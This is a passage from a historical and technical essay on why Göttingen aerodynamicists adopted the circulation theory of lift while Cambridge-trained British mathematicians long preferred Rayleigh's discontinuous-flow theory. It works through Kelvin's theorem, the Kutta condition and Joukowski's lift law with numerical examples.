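# The circulation theory of lift: why Göttingen used it and Cambridge-trained mathematicians resisted it, 1907–1930

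## The problem of lift and the frictionless fluid

According to the circulation theory of lift, the lift on a wing is proportional to the circulation of the air around it, which measures, roughly, how much faster the air moves over the wing than beneath it. The theory is now standard in aerodynamics courses, but between about 1907 and 1930 German and British experts disagreed about it. Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues at the University of Göttingen used it to compute the lift of wings, treating the air as frictionless. Most of the Cambridge-trained mathematicians who dominated British aerodynamics thought it explained nothing. They worked first on a rival theory, in which a wake of still air trails behind the wing, and then on the equations of fluids with friction.

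Both groups had learned the same hydrodynamics. In his Cambridge textbook *Hydrodynamics* (1895), Horace Lamb had already worked out the sideways force on a cylinder with circulation around it, citing Lord Rayleigh's 1878 paper on the curved flight of tennis balls. Rayleigh later led the British research on flight. *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the outline of a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, states that the British knew of the German work, found it "unattractive and unhelpful", and accepted its superiority only around 1926. As late as 1925, the Cambridge-trained engineer Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why an aerofoil lifts, a remark reprinted in a 2012 column in the pilots' magazine *Flying*. By then designers in Germany had been calculating lift for years. The sociologist David Bloor's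 history *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011) examines why able people who knew the same equations judged one theory so differently, which is also the main question here.

The people who matter most are these.

| Person | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Lord Rayleigh | Cambridge physicist; calculated the force on an inclined plate with still fluid behind it (1876); president of the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the British government's scientific committee on flight, from 1909 |
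| Horace Lamb | Author of the standard English textbook of hydrodynamics |
| Frederick Lanchester | Engineer and car maker; described lift by circulation in the 1890s and published a book on it in 1907 |
| G. I. Taylor | Cambridge physicist; an early critic of the theory who helped to interpret British tests of it in the 1920s |
| Leonard Bairstow | Head of wind-tunnel research at the National Physical Laboratory; later looked for lift in the equations of viscous flow |
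| Richard Southwell | Cambridge-trained engineer; called the problem of lift unsolved in 1925 |
| Hermann Glauert | Cambridge-trained mathematician; argued for the theory in Britain after the war and wrote its English textbook (1926) |
| Wilhelm Kutta | Munich mathematician; calculated the lift of a curved plate from circulation (1902) |
| Nikolai Joukowski | Moscow professor; proved a general law of lift (1906) and derived aerofoil shapes from the theory (about 1910) |
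| Felix Klein | Göttingen mathematician; founded technical institutes there and brought Prandtl from Hannover (1904) |
| Ludwig Prandtl | Engineer; proposed the boundary layer (1904) and a theory of wings of finite span (during the First World War) |
| Albert Betz | Prandtl's colleague; compared the theory with wind-tunnel measurements |
| Max Munk | Prandtl's student; found how a wing should spread its lift along the span to keep drag low |

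### Forces on a wing

Air presses on a wing and rubs along it, and together these effects produce a single force. Engineers split this force into lift, at right angles to the direction of flight, and drag, directly against it. The forces are the same whether a wing moves through still air or air streams past a fixed wing, so the calculations below all use a fixed body in a stream of speed U. An aerofoil is the cross-section of a wing from front to back. Its chord is the straight line from the leading edge to the trailing edge, and the angle between the chord and the oncoming air is the angle of incidence, which pilots now call the angle of attack.

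To compare wings of different sizes and speeds, engineers divide the lift L by the wing area A and by half the air density ρ times the speed squared. The result is the lift coefficient:

C_L = L / (½ρU²A)

At small angles of incidence, the lift coefficient rises almost linearly with the angle. The textbook chapter *Subsonic flight* estimates that a Cessna 150, a light two-seater, flies at about 1.5 degrees when cruising at 200 km/h and needs about 12 degrees at half that speed. At 16 degrees the wing stalls, meaning that the air no longer follows the upper surface and most of the lift disappears. Ordinary flight therefore uses a narrow range of small angles, and the circulation theory works only in that range.

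### The perfect fluid and circulation

A perfect fluid is an imagined fluid with constant density and no viscosity. Viscosity is the internal friction by which neighbouring layers of a fluid drag on one another. For air at the speeds of early aeroplanes, constant density was a harmless assumption, and the argument was about the absence of viscosity. A perfect fluid can press on a wall but slides along it without friction.

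Most of the classical theory concerns potential flow, in which small elements of fluid may stretch as they travel but do not spin. The velocity is then the gradient (the slope in each direction) of a single function φ, the velocity potential, and if the density ρ is constant, φ obeys Laplace's equation, ∇²φ = 0. As Lamb pointed out, the same equation governs gravitation, electrostatics and the steady flow of heat, so a mathematician trained on those subjects already had the methods for solving it. The equation is also linear, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Once the speed q is known, the pressure p in a steady flow follows from Bernoulli's law, p + ½ρq² = constant (neglecting gravity), so the pressure is lower where the fluid moves faster.

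Circulation is a sum taken around a closed loop. Go once around the loop in short steps, multiply the length ds of each step by the part of the fluid's velocity that points along it, and add up the products:

Γ = ∮ q cos α ds

where α is the angle between the velocity and the step. In a uniform stream Γ is zero, because the steps taken with the stream cancel those taken against it. In a vortex whose speed falls off with the distance r from its centre as k/r, every circle about the centre has the same circulation, 2πr × k/r = 2πk. Away from the centre no element of this vortex spins, so it is a potential flow. A potential flow can thus have circulation, provided that the loop goes round something, such as a solid body, that stops it from shrinking to a point within the fluid.

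The circular cylinder is the simplest example. Let a stream of speed U meet a cylinder of radius a, and add a vortex of circulation Γ centred on its axis, turning so that it runs with the stream over the top. The velocity along the surface, counted positive from front to back over the top, is

2U sin θ + Γ/(2πa)

where θ is the angle around the cylinder from its front point. Without the second term the speeds above and below are equal, as are those in front and behind, so the pressures balance and there is no force. With it the air moves faster above, the pressure there drops, and adding up the pressures over the whole surface gives an upward force on each unit of length:

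L = ρUΓ

Suppose the cylinder is a metre in diameter, the wind blows at 20 metres per second, the circulation is 10 square metres per second and the air has a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The air then passes the top at about 43 metres per second and the bottom at about 37, and the lift on each metre of the cylinder's length is 240 newtons, roughly the weight of 24 kilograms. Every particle of air still travels from front to back and none goes round the cylinder, although the word "circulation" led some readers to think otherwise.

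Lamb treated the same case with the cylinder moving through fluid at rest far away. With no external force, the cylinder moves in a circle. Under a constant pull, such as a weight, it follows a looping or wavy path at right angles to the pull, with no net movement in the direction of the pull. Lamb called this result "remarkable". An example of a body held up by circulation was therefore in print in Cambridge in 1895. But the calculation does not determine the amount of circulation, because any value of Γ satisfies the equations for the same cylinder in the same stream.

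### D'Alembert's paradox

Without circulation, a perfect fluid in steady potential flow exerts neither lift nor drag on a body. The absence of drag is the better-known half of this result and is named after Jean le Rond d'Alembert. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) traces it to 1745, when Leonhard Euler added a long commentary to his translation of an English book on gunnery. Euler followed a thin channel of fluid past a body and found that the force it exerted on the body was proportional to 1 − (v/v₀) cos β, where v₀ is the speed far upstream, v the speed at the end of the channel and β the angle through which the fluid has turned. If the channel extends far enough for the fluid to regain its original speed and direction, the expression is zero. Euler saw this but refused to believe that it applied to air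 or water, so he ended the channel close to the body, using a doubtful argument about how fluid can push. In 1768 d'Alembert accepted the zero for bodies with matching front and rear, and left it as a puzzle. In 1846 Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant extended the result to bodies of any shape and suggested the neglect of viscosity as a possible cause.

In the modern proof, Grimberg and colleagues draw a very large sphere around the body. In a steady flow, any force on the body must show up at the sphere, either as a difference between the momentum flowing in and the momentum flowing out, or as an unbalanced pressure. As the sphere grows, the flow across it approaches the undisturbed stream, and in the limit both contributions vanish, so there is neither drag nor lift. They add in a note that the lift can survive if there is circulation. For a wing of unlimited span, this is because the extra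 velocity due to circulation falls off only as 1/r, where r is the distance from the wing, while the length of a loop around the wing grows as r. A contribution therefore remains however large the loop is.

A second proof that there is no drag uses energy. A body held back by drag would do work on the fluid. That energy would have to turn into heat, which needs friction, or flow away to great distances, which potential flow does not allow. Lift is at right angles to the motion and does no work, so this proof puts no limit on it. A wing of unlimited span in a perfect fluid can have any amount of lift without drag.

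Unlike a cylinder, a plate or aerofoil can have a sharp edge, and Lamb showed that potential flow round such an edge reaches infinite speed. Even if the edge is slightly rounded, the speed is so high that the pressure would have to become negative, which ordinary fluids cannot sustain. Both theories of the wing addressed this defect in the textbook flow. Rayleigh let the stream break away at both edges of the plate, with still fluid between. Kutta and Joukowski kept the stream attached and chose the one value of Γ for which it leaves the trailing edge smoothly.

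### Kelvin's theorem

The chief British objection to circulation rested on a theorem that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published in *On Vortex Motion* (1869). Kelvin was not thinking of wings. He wanted to illustrate the hypothesis that a frictionless liquid fills all space and that matter is nothing but motion in it, and for that purpose he needed motions that last. Consider a fluid without viscosity whose density is constant or depends on the pressure alone, and let the only outside forces on it be ones, like gravity, that have a single-valued potential. Then the circulation around any closed loop that moves with the fluid, so that it always consists of the same particles, does not change with time:

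DΓ/Dt = 0

The short proof in Lamb starts with a line of fluid particles from A to B and sums the velocity along it, as for a circulation. A single quantity, made up of the speed, the pressure and the potential of the outside forces, determines how this sum changes. The sum grows at a rate equal to the quantity's value at B minus its value at A. If the line is closed, A and B are the same point, so the difference is zero and the circulation stays constant.

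Before an aeroplane takes off, the air is at rest and the circulation around every loop in it is zero. If air were a perfect fluid, a large loop of air drawn around the wing before the wing moved would still have zero circulation at any later time. So although circulation around a wing is possible in a perfect fluid, it could not develop around a wing that started from rest.

Popular accounts often turn this into a stronger claim. The column in *Flying* calls ideal fluids "inherently circulation-free" and circulation in them "mathematically illegal", and it says that air without viscosity would give no lift. Lamb's cylinder is a counterexample to all three claims. The column is right, however, that perfect-fluid theory offered no means of starting a circulation, and Fred Starr (2011), reviewing Bloor's book, correctly says that such a flow could not *develop* in a perfect fluid. The strength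 of the British objection depends on this distinction between having a circulation and starting one. Kelvin's theorem shows that the circulation theory, as a theory of a perfect fluid, cannot explain the origin of the lift, but it gives no reason to doubt the lift computed for a wing in steady flight that already has its circulation.

### Viscosity and the boundary layer

If the missing friction was the trouble, the obvious remedy was to put it back. The equations for doing so had existed for decades. Claude-Louis Navier derived them in 1822 and George Stokes, independently, in 1845. For constant density they are

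ρ(∂v/∂t + v·∇v) = −∇p + μ∇²v,  ∇·v = 0

where **v** is now the velocity with its direction and μ measures the viscosity. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small piece of fluid, the right side is the force on it from pressure and from friction, and the second equation keeps its volume constant. What makes them hard is the term v·∇v, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. Because of it solutions no longer add, and the method that served so well for potential flow is lost. Prandtl, in *On Fluid Motion with Very Small Friction* (1904), noted that apart from one-dimensional problems the known solutions all left out the fluid's inertia or gave it no role. That may do for a small sphere sinking slowly through syrup. Around a wing inertia far outweighs friction almost everywhere, yet dropping the friction altogether leads straight back to d'Alembert. Southwell, in the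 lecture of 1925, called these "about the most intractable equations in the whole of mathematical physics".

Prandtl himself proposed avoiding the full equations altogether, in a ten-minute talk to a congress of mathematicians at Heidelberg. John D. Anderson (2005) sets out the argument in *Physics Today*. Fluid touching a solid surface sticks to it. If the viscosity is very small, the speed climbs from zero at the surface to nearly its full value within a very thin layer, called the boundary layer. Friction matters only in this layer, and outside it the fluid moves as a perfect fluid. Within the layer, the Navier–Stokes equations reduce to simpler ones that can be solved step by step from the front of the body to the rear, instead of everywhere at once. *Subsonic flight* gives the layer's greatest thickness on the wing of the Cessna at cruising speed as about 3.5 millimetres if the flow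 in it is smooth and 27 millimetres if it is turbulent.

The paper also explained why a flow sometimes leaves a surface. Where the pressure rises in the direction of flow, the fluid outside the boundary layer is fast enough to keep moving forward, but the fluid inside has lost too much energy to friction. It stops and turns away from the wall, carrying its spin into the stream. Kelvin's theorem does not apply to fluid that has passed through such a layer, so the boundary layer was at least a possible source of the circulation that a perfect fluid could not generate.

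Hardly anyone outside Göttingen took up Prandtl's boundary-layer theory for years. Anderson measures the delay by Lamb's textbook, which gave the boundary layer one paragraph in its 1924 edition and a whole section in its 1932 edition. For a wing at a small angle, where the layer stays attached almost to the trailing edge, the theory made it reasonable to treat the air outside the layer as a perfect fluid. But it did not by itself give a value for Γ, which was needed to calculate the lift.

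## The British theory of a wing with still air behind it

In the British theory, the stream leaves a plate at each edge, and the air behind the plate stays still. Rayleigh called this still region "dead water". This flow avoids both d'Alembert's zero force and the infinite speed that would occur if the stream turned round a sharp edge. Two surfaces, one from each edge, divide the still air from the moving air. The velocity jumps across them, so mathematicians call them surfaces of discontinuity and the whole pattern a discontinuous flow. For an inclined plate, it is also called Rayleigh flow.

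The force follows from Bernoulli's law. The still air behind the plate has the same pressure throughout, and in the theory this equals the pressure of the distant stream. On the front of the plate the air slows down, so its pressure rises above that of the distant stream. The excess is greatest, at ½ρU², where the stream divides and the air stops. Towards the edges the air speeds up again and the excess falls to zero. The air therefore pushes harder on the front than on the back. Without friction the net force is at right angles to the plate, so on a tilted plate it acts partly upwards, as lift, and partly backwards, as drag.

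D'Alembert's result still holds for the flows it covers, but its proof assumes that the disturbance dies away in every direction. Here it does not, because the wake never closes. Rayleigh calculated the boundary of the wake for a plate square to the stream and found that the wake widens without limit, so any sphere drawn around the plate, however large, cuts through still air. A plate that started from rest would have to pull an ever longer body of air along with it, and the work done against the drag would go into moving that air.

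### Rayleigh's formula for an inclined plate

The idea came from the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who pointed out in 1868 that nothing in the definition of a perfect fluid prevents neighbouring layers from slipping past each other at different speeds. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech quote his conclusion that a perfectly sharp edge must tear the passing fluid apart and create a surface of separation. Gustav Kirchhoff then found an exact solution for a plate. He also described the flow past a plate set obliquely to the stream, but did not calculate the forces on it. Rayleigh calculated them in *On the Resistance of Fluids* (1876). In a note of 1899 he added that Thiesen seemed to have published the same formulae a little earlier.

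Rayleigh wanted to replace an older rule that the force on an inclined plate varies as the square of the sine of its angle α to the stream. The rule rested on the argument that a thin plate moving edgeways through a frictionless fluid disturbs nothing, so only the stream's velocity at right angles to the plate, U sin α, can matter. Rayleigh called this argument "quite worthless". As evidence he quoted the naval engineer William Froude, who had observed that a sailing ship drifts sideways faster just after tacking than when she has picked up speed again. Froude also suggested an experiment in which someone in a moving boat holds an oar blade face-on to the water, then sways it edgeways. The pressure on the blade rises sharply, so the edgeways motion adds to the force across it. Rayleigh's flow accounts for this, because the pressure where the stream divides depends on the whole speed U. He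 expected the effect to be of "vital importance in the problem of artificial flight".

The difficulty in calculating the force is that nobody knows beforehand where the surfaces of discontinuity lie. Kirchhoff's method gets round this by working with the velocity of the fluid instead of its position:

1. Along the plate the direction of the flow is known, though its speed is not. Along the surfaces of discontinuity it is the other way round. The pressure there equals that of the still air, so by Bernoulli's law the speed is U, but the direction is unknown.
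2. Draw a diagram whose two axes are the components of the velocity. The plate becomes a straight line, and the two surfaces together become a semicircle of radius U. The unknown boundary has turned into the outline of a half-disc. (Rayleigh plotted the reciprocal of the speed, which changes the figure but not the principle.)
3. Draw a second diagram whose axes are the velocity potential and the stream function, a quantity that stays constant along each line of flow. Here the boundary is simply a straight cut.
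4. Find the conformal map between the two diagrams, that is, a transformation that preserves small angles. It gives the velocity for each value of the potential. Integration then recovers the positions in the actual flow, and Bernoulli's law supplies the pressures.

Taking the speed and density of the stream as 1, Rayleigh found that the plate has a width of (4 + π sin α)/sin⁴α and that the total force on each unit of its length is π/sin³α. Dividing the force by the width gives the mean pressure. Written as a coefficient, which means dividing by ½ρU² as for lift, the force at right angles to the plate is

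C_N = 2π sin α / (4 + π sin α)

At 5 degrees, sin α is 0.0872, the numerator is 0.548 and the denominator is 4.274, so C_N is about 0.128. At 90 degrees, C_N is 2π/(4 + π), or about 0.88, which is Kirchhoff's earlier result. The lift coefficient is C_N cos α and the drag coefficient is C_N sin α. The table also shows how far from the leading edge the resultant force acts, as a fraction of the chord.

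| Angle | C_N, sine-squared rule | C_N, Rayleigh | Lift, Rayleigh | Drag, Rayleigh | Point of action, Rayleigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.011 | 0.33 |
| 10° | 0.030 | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.042 | 0.34 |
| 15° | 0.067 | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.087 | 0.35 |
| 39° | 0.396 | 0.662 | 0.514 | 0.416 | 0.40 |
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.50 |

At 5 degrees, the force Rayleigh calculated is about seventeen times that given by the old rule, a welcome correction for anyone wondering whether flight was possible. The lift is greatest at about 39 degrees, compared with 55 degrees under the old rule.

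The last column also had practical consequences for pivoted plates. At very small angles the force acts 5/16 of the way back from the leading edge, so a plate pivoted further forward than this has only one stable position, edge-on to the stream. A plate pivoted along its centre line turns broadside to the stream, which Rayleigh confirmed by moving a small pivoted piece of brass through water. He knew of no measurements of where the force acts, but he noted that shipbuilders made the front part of a balanced rudder about half as wide as the rear part, close to his ratio of 5 to 11.

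For the force itself, Rayleigh relied on experiments with a whirling machine in water that Samuel Vince had published in 1798. He thought the agreement remarkably good but the apparatus too small to settle the matter. He had also scaled his theoretical values to make the largest equal to 1, so the comparison tested how the force changes with the angle but not whether the theory gave forces of the right size.

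William Thomson had objected at a meeting in Glasgow that surfaces of discontinuity are unstable. Rayleigh agreed, because a slight swelling in such a surface causes pressures that enlarge it, but he expected the instability to begin too far behind the plate to affect the force much. He also expected friction to make only a modest difference.

Rayleigh also wrote that, in theory, a builder could fill part of the still region with solid material without changing the flow or the force. In practice, if the solid comes too close to the surface of discontinuity, the fluid between them seems to be "sucked out", and the stream then follows the solid. He gave the example of well-designed ships, whose resistance, he said, depends only on skin friction. The stream can also follow an aerofoil at a small angle, so Rayleigh's own paper contained a reason to doubt that discontinuous flow would describe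 the flow around one.

### Extensions under the Advisory Committee

When the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics began its work under Rayleigh, the available British theory of lift assumed still air behind the wing. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, British researchers based their picture of the flow past a wing on Rayleigh's analysis of the flow past a plate.

The committee soon published a 96-page treatment of the mathematics by Sir George Greenhill, who had taught for many years at the Artillery College in Woolwich. *Report on the Theory of a Stream Line past a Plane Barrier* (Greenhill, 1910), number 19 in the committee's series of reports, covers flow past flat barriers and the discontinuity at their edges, with an application to the aeroplane.

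Designers had long known that an arched wing section lifts better than a flat one, so George Hartley Bryan, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of aeroplane stability, and Robert Jones calculated discontinuous flow past a bent plane, the simplest substitute for an arched wing. They wrote "with special reference to aeroplane problems", as their title put it. Two leading mathematicians refereed the paper for the Royal Society. Love, in his *Referee's report* (1914), found errors in the calculations but checked the important results and the arithmetic himself. Lamb, in his *Referee's report* (1915), suggested many cuts. Both recommended publication, and the paper appeared in the society's *Proceedings* in June 1915. Discontinuous flow was thus still a respectable subject for wing research almost a year into the war.

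The theory also reached students near the end of the war. W. L. Cowley and Hyman Levy, who worked at the National Physical Laboratory, included it in their 1918 textbook, *Aeronautics in Theory and Experiment*, although its predictions of lift were by then far from the experimental results.

### The missing suction

The theory limits the force on a plate. By Bernoulli's law, the pressure on the front can exceed that of the stream by at most ½ρU², and the pressure on the back equals that of the stream, so C_N cannot exceed 1. Rayleigh described a case that reaches this limit, a box with its open end towards the stream and sides long enough to keep the air at the bottom still. Bending a plate can bring more of the air in front of it nearly to rest, but it cannot raise C_N above 1.

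In Rayleigh's theory, the lift coefficient of a flat plate never exceeds 0.51. A monoplane with 15 square metres of wing, flying at 90 kilometres per hour in air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, shows how low this is. If its wing behaved like Rayleigh's plate at 5 degrees, its lift would be about 720 newtons, enough to hold up 73 kilograms. To hold up a 400-kilogram aeroplane at the same speed, the wing would need a lift coefficient of 0.70, which is above the theory's maximum. Real aeroplanes flew at small angles and could produce more lift than they needed. In a wind tunnel, a thin flat plate that reaches from wall to wall has a lift coefficient of roughly 0.5 at 5 degrees, about four times Rayleigh's figure and close to the value from circulation theory.

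Pressure measurements showed where the missing force came from. Before the war, Gustave Eiffel in Paris and the staff of the National Physical Laboratory drilled small holes in model wings and measured the pressure at each. They found strong suction on the upper surface, meaning pressure well below that of the stream, and this suction supplied more of the lift than the raised pressure on the lower surface. In Rayleigh flow, the upper surface lies in still air at the pressure of the stream, so there can be no suction on it. Adjusting the formula could not fix this, because the theory assigned the whole force to the lower surface.

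A plate square to the wind was a fairer test, because the air does separate from both its edges. Theodore von Kármán and Rubach challenged the theory even for this case in January 1912, in a paper printed in German in *Physikalische Zeitschrift* and available in English in *An Introduction to the Laws of Air Resistance of Aerofoils*. They asked what flow a viscous fluid approaches as its viscosity decreases, and called this the fundamental point of the resistance problem. Since the measured resistance hardly depends on viscosity, they expected the limit to be some flow that is possible in a perfect fluid. But they were certain that it could be neither the attached flow nor Kirchhoff's discontinuous flow. Kármán instead proposed a wake containing two staggered rows of vortices, now called a vortex street, and derived a formula for the resistance from their dimensions.

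Arthur Fage and F. C. Johansen of the National Physical Laboratory carried out the most detailed British test. In *On the Flow of Air behind an Inclined Flat Plate of Infinite Span* (1927), they examined the two-dimensional case that Rayleigh had calculated. Their plate stretched across the wind tunnel to keep air from escaping round the ends. They set it at different angles, measured the pressures on its two faces and explored the wake with a fine heated wire, which passing air cools by an amount that depends on the air's speed. They also used smoke to photograph the flow.

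Close to the plate, the flow in the photograph looked much as Helmholtz had imagined. Thin bands of spinning air left the edges and separated the moving stream from a "dead-water" region. Further back, the bands were unstable and rolled up into a vortex street. With the plate at about 30 to 90 degrees to the wind, the number of vortices leaving each edge per second, multiplied by the plate's width as seen from the front and divided by the wind speed, stayed near 0.15. A plate 15 centimetres wide and square to a wind of 10 metres per second would therefore shed about ten vortices a second from each edge.

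With the plate square to the wind, the measured C_N was about 2.1, but the theory predicted 0.88. Tunnel walls raise the measured figure somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The pressure behind the plate was below that of the stream by about 1.4 times ½ρU², so suction on the back accounted for roughly two-thirds of the force. The front contributed the remaining 0.7 or so, fairly close to the predicted 0.88. Rayleigh's theory was therefore tolerable for the front of the plate, and its main error was the assumption about the air behind. By Bernoulli's law, a pressure that low means the air just outside the wake was moving at about one and a half times the speed of the stream, whereas the theory requires the two speeds to be equal. Rayleigh had hoped that whatever happened to the unstable surfaces would happen too far back to matter, but the pressure in the wake was much lower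 than he had assumed, right up to the plate.

### Why the theory lasted

Discontinuous flow still had some value for its users, despite the weak forces it predicted. A single calculation gave both lift and drag, without friction. Circulation around a wing of unlimited span gives no drag, which is a serious omission for an engineer choosing an engine. Discontinuous flow also resembled the real flow over a stalled wing, where a broad, sluggish wake covers most of the upper surface, much as in Rayleigh's picture. The theory put the pressure in that wake too high, but it had already corrected the sine-squared rule by a large factor. A mathematician could therefore reasonably expect that a better shape than a flat plate would bring it closer still to the measurements.

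The theory also appealed to mathematicians because the shape and angle of a plate fully determined the flow, once they assumed that the stream left the plate at both edges. Circulation theory, however, needed an extra rule to select the value of Γ.

Anyone who rejected circulation because a perfect fluid could not produce it, however, faced a similar question about the surfaces of discontinuity at the edges of Rayleigh's wake. Such a surface is a sheet of concentrated spin, and it is hard to see how one could form in a perfect fluid that had no spin to begin with. George Stokes and William Thomson argued about this for much of their lives. Stokes held that these surfaces do form when a perfect liquid flows past a solid, and that they make the flow unstable. Thomson replied that this would violate the basic theorems of hydrodynamics, and that viscosity must be involved. They still disagreed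 when Stokes wrote his last letter to Thomson on the subject in 1901.

The British gave up the theory gradually. The publisher's description of *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* puts more than a decade between their discovery of its failings and the end of their resistance to circulation. If that resistance ended around 1926, they knew of the failings by about 1915, the year in which Bryan and Jones published. Cowley and Levy's textbook still taught the theory three years later, although it was known to give poor results for wings. Mathematicians continued to work on it for longer. *On Curved Barriers*, from about 1923, is about how the solution for a curved barrier takes account of the barrier's extent as well as its curvature, a problem that is interesting apart from its use for aeroplanes. In 1927 Fage and Johansen listed the theory of Kirchhoff and Rayleigh simply as one of the earliest attempts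 to calculate the resistance of a plate. Some of the British researchers who had lost faith in the theory turned to the equations of viscous flow before they turned to circulation.

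## Kutta and Joukowski: lift from circulation around an aerofoil

With circulation, the air above the wing moves faster and has a lower pressure, which provides the suction that Rayleigh's theory lacked. Lamb's textbook already contained the calculation for a circular cylinder. Wilhelm Kutta in Munich and Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow extended it to wing-like shapes by deforming the cylinder into a plate, an arc or an aerofoil. Both treated the wing as infinitely long, which made the flow the same in every cross-section and reduced the problem to two dimensions.

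### From a cylinder to a flat plate

The deformation is a conformal map, the kind of transformation that Kirchhoff and Rayleigh had used to find the shape of the wake. Write each point of the plane as a complex number x + iy, where x and y are its coordinates and i is the square root of −1. Let ζ stand for points around the cylinder and z for points around the wing. The calculation then has four steps:

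1. Let a stream of speed U flow past a cylinder of radius a, rising at an angle α to the horizontal axis.
2. Add a vortex of circulation Γ centred on the cylinder. Its air runs in circles, so none of it crosses the cylinder's surface, and its speed dies away with distance, so the far stream stays as it was.
3. Move every point according to the rule z = ζ + a²/ζ. Far from the cylinder the second term is negligible and nothing changes. On the cylinder, a point at angle φ has ζ = a(cos φ + i sin φ) and a²/ζ = a(cos φ − i sin φ). The imaginary parts cancel, leaving z = 2a cos φ. As φ goes once round the circle, z runs along a straight line from 2a to −2a and back. The circle has become a flat plate with a chord of 4a.
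4. Carry the flow across with the points. The speed at each point near the plate is the speed at the matching point near the cylinder, divided by the factor |1 − a²/ζ²|, which measures how much the map stretches the plane there.

The vortex in the second step would have infinite speed at its centre. In *The Vortex Theory and Its Significance in Aviation*, a lecture he gave at Göttingen in 1926, Betz (1930) pointed out that such a flow is possible only if the fluid excludes the centre and a small region around it. Here the solid body occupies that region.

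Nothing in the four steps determines Γ, so they produce a whole family of flows past the same plate at the same angle. Taha (2026), in *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"*, writes the family as

**u** = **u**₀ + Γ**u**₁

where **u**₀ is the velocity without circulation and **u**₁ is the velocity due to one unit of circulation. Whatever the value of Γ, the flow conserves mass and momentum, slides along the plate without crossing it, and approaches the undisturbed stream far away. The theory of a perfect fluid imposes no other conditions on a steady flow.

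Taha, who has proposed a different rule for selecting Γ, answers the old complaint that the theory simply assumes circulation. The steady equations have solutions with circulation, just as a cubic equation has several roots, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer Γ = 0. This is a good answer for steady flow, but it leaves open how the circulation starts, as Taha accepts, and which value of Γ belongs to a particular wing.

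### The Kutta condition

The missing rule comes from the sharp edges of the plate, which correspond to the points ζ = a and ζ = −a, where the stretching factor is zero. Dividing by this factor makes the speed at an edge infinite unless the speed at the matching point on the cylinder is also zero.

On the cylinder the surface speed is 2U sin θ + Γ/(2πa), with θ measured from the point that faces the stream. The trailing edge of the plate corresponds to θ = 180° + α, where the speed is

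Γ/(2πa) − 2U sin α

Without circulation, and with the plate at 5 degrees, this comes to −0.17U. The minus sign means that air from beneath the plate turns round the trailing edge onto the upper surface, and at the edge of the plate its speed is infinite. Adding some circulation reduces the speed on the cylinder, but any remainder, however small, still gives an infinite speed on the plate. Only one value leaves no remainder:

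Γ = 4πaU sin α = πcU sin α

where c = 4a is the chord. The speed on the cylinder and the stretching factor then both vanish at the edge, and their ratio approaches the finite value U cos α. Air from above and below the plate meets at the trailing edge and leaves smoothly, at slightly less than the speed of the stream. This is the Kutta condition.

A tilted plate has two sharp edges, however, and a single constant can make the speed finite at only one of them. Kutta (1910), in *Über eine mit den Grundlagen des Flugproblems in Beziehung stehende zweidimensionale Strömung* ("On a two-dimensional flow connected with the foundations of the problem of flight"), noted that each direction of the stream has two equally correct mathematical solutions, one with finite speed at the rear edge and one with finite speed at the front edge. He rejected the flow that is smooth at the front because friction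 in it would drive the plate forwards instead of holding it back. He also thought, from observation, that a flow is more stable when the air leaves the edge briskly. Kutta therefore based his rule for choosing Γ on physical judgement about real fluids, and did not claim to have derived it from the equations of a perfect fluid.

### Joukowski's theorem and a plate at 5 degrees

Joukowski published the general law of lift in 1906, in the bulletin of the aerodynamic institute at Kuchino, near Moscow. For a body of any cross-section in a steady stream, the force on each unit of span is at right angles to the stream and equals

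L = ρUΓ

His derivation follows the momentum of the air passing through a very large circle of radius R around the wing. At that distance the circulation adds a velocity of Γ/(2πR) to the stream, directed upwards in front of the wing and downwards behind it. Air therefore enters the circle with some upward momentum and leaves with some downward momentum, a change of ½ρUΓ per second. The circulation also speeds up the air at the top of the circle and slows it at the bottom, so the pressure is lower at the top and the air inside the circle is pushed upwards with a force of ½ρUΓ. The wing has to overcome this push and also give the air its downward momentum, so it presses down on the air with a force of ρUΓ, and the air presses up on the wing with the same force. Neither R nor the shape of the body appears in the result. Kutta proved the law differently, by working out how the energy of the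 surrounding fluid would change if the wing moved a short distance.

For the plate, the law and the Kutta condition together give a lift of πρcU² sin α on each unit of span. Dividing by ½ρU²c gives the lift coefficient:

C_L = 2π sin α

At 5 degrees, circulation theory gives a lift coefficient of about 0.55. Rayleigh's coefficient for the same plate is 2π sin α/(4 + π sin α), so the force from circulation theory is larger by a factor of 4 + π sin α, or about 4.3. The monoplane in the earlier example would have a lift of about 3,080 newtons at 5 degrees instead of 720. That is enough to support 314 kilograms, and at 6.4 degrees the wing would support the aeroplane's full 400 kilograms. These figures are for a wing of infinite span. A wing of finite span lifts less at the same angle, so it would have to fly at a steeper one.

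### Suction at the leading edge

The result seems to contradict the argument behind Rayleigh's drag, which is that without friction the force on a tilted plate must be at right angles to the plate. Under Joukowski's law, the force is at right angles to the stream, so there is no drag.

Kutta resolved the contradiction by adding up the pressures. Those on the two faces of the plate give a force at right angles to it, with a coefficient of 2π sin α cos α. The rest of the force comes from the leading edge, where the speed is still infinite. An infinitely low pressure acts on an infinitely thin edge, which produces a finite force that pulls the plate forwards along its own length, with a coefficient of 2π sin²α. At 5 degrees the two coefficients are 0.546 and 0.048. The forward part of the pull exactly cancels the backward part of the force on the faces.

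A force of this kind is hard to take literally, and Kutta examined how much of it would remain in real air. He considered an arched plate with a chord of 2 metres, at about 9.5 degrees to a wind of 10 metres per second. The impossible negative pressures occur only within 0.035 millimetres of the edge, so the slightest rounding removes them. But with rounding on a scale of about 0.6 millimetres, the air near the edge still reaches 103 metres per second, and its speed changes by up to 75 metres per second within a millimetre. Kutta concluded that friction would then destroy nearly all the suction. For a much blunter nose, 12 to 25 centimetres thick, he calculated a top speed of 29 metres per second and a change of only 0.6 metres per second per millimetre, and he expected most of the suction to remain. He thought that preserving this suction was the real purpose of the thickened front edge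 on birds' wings.

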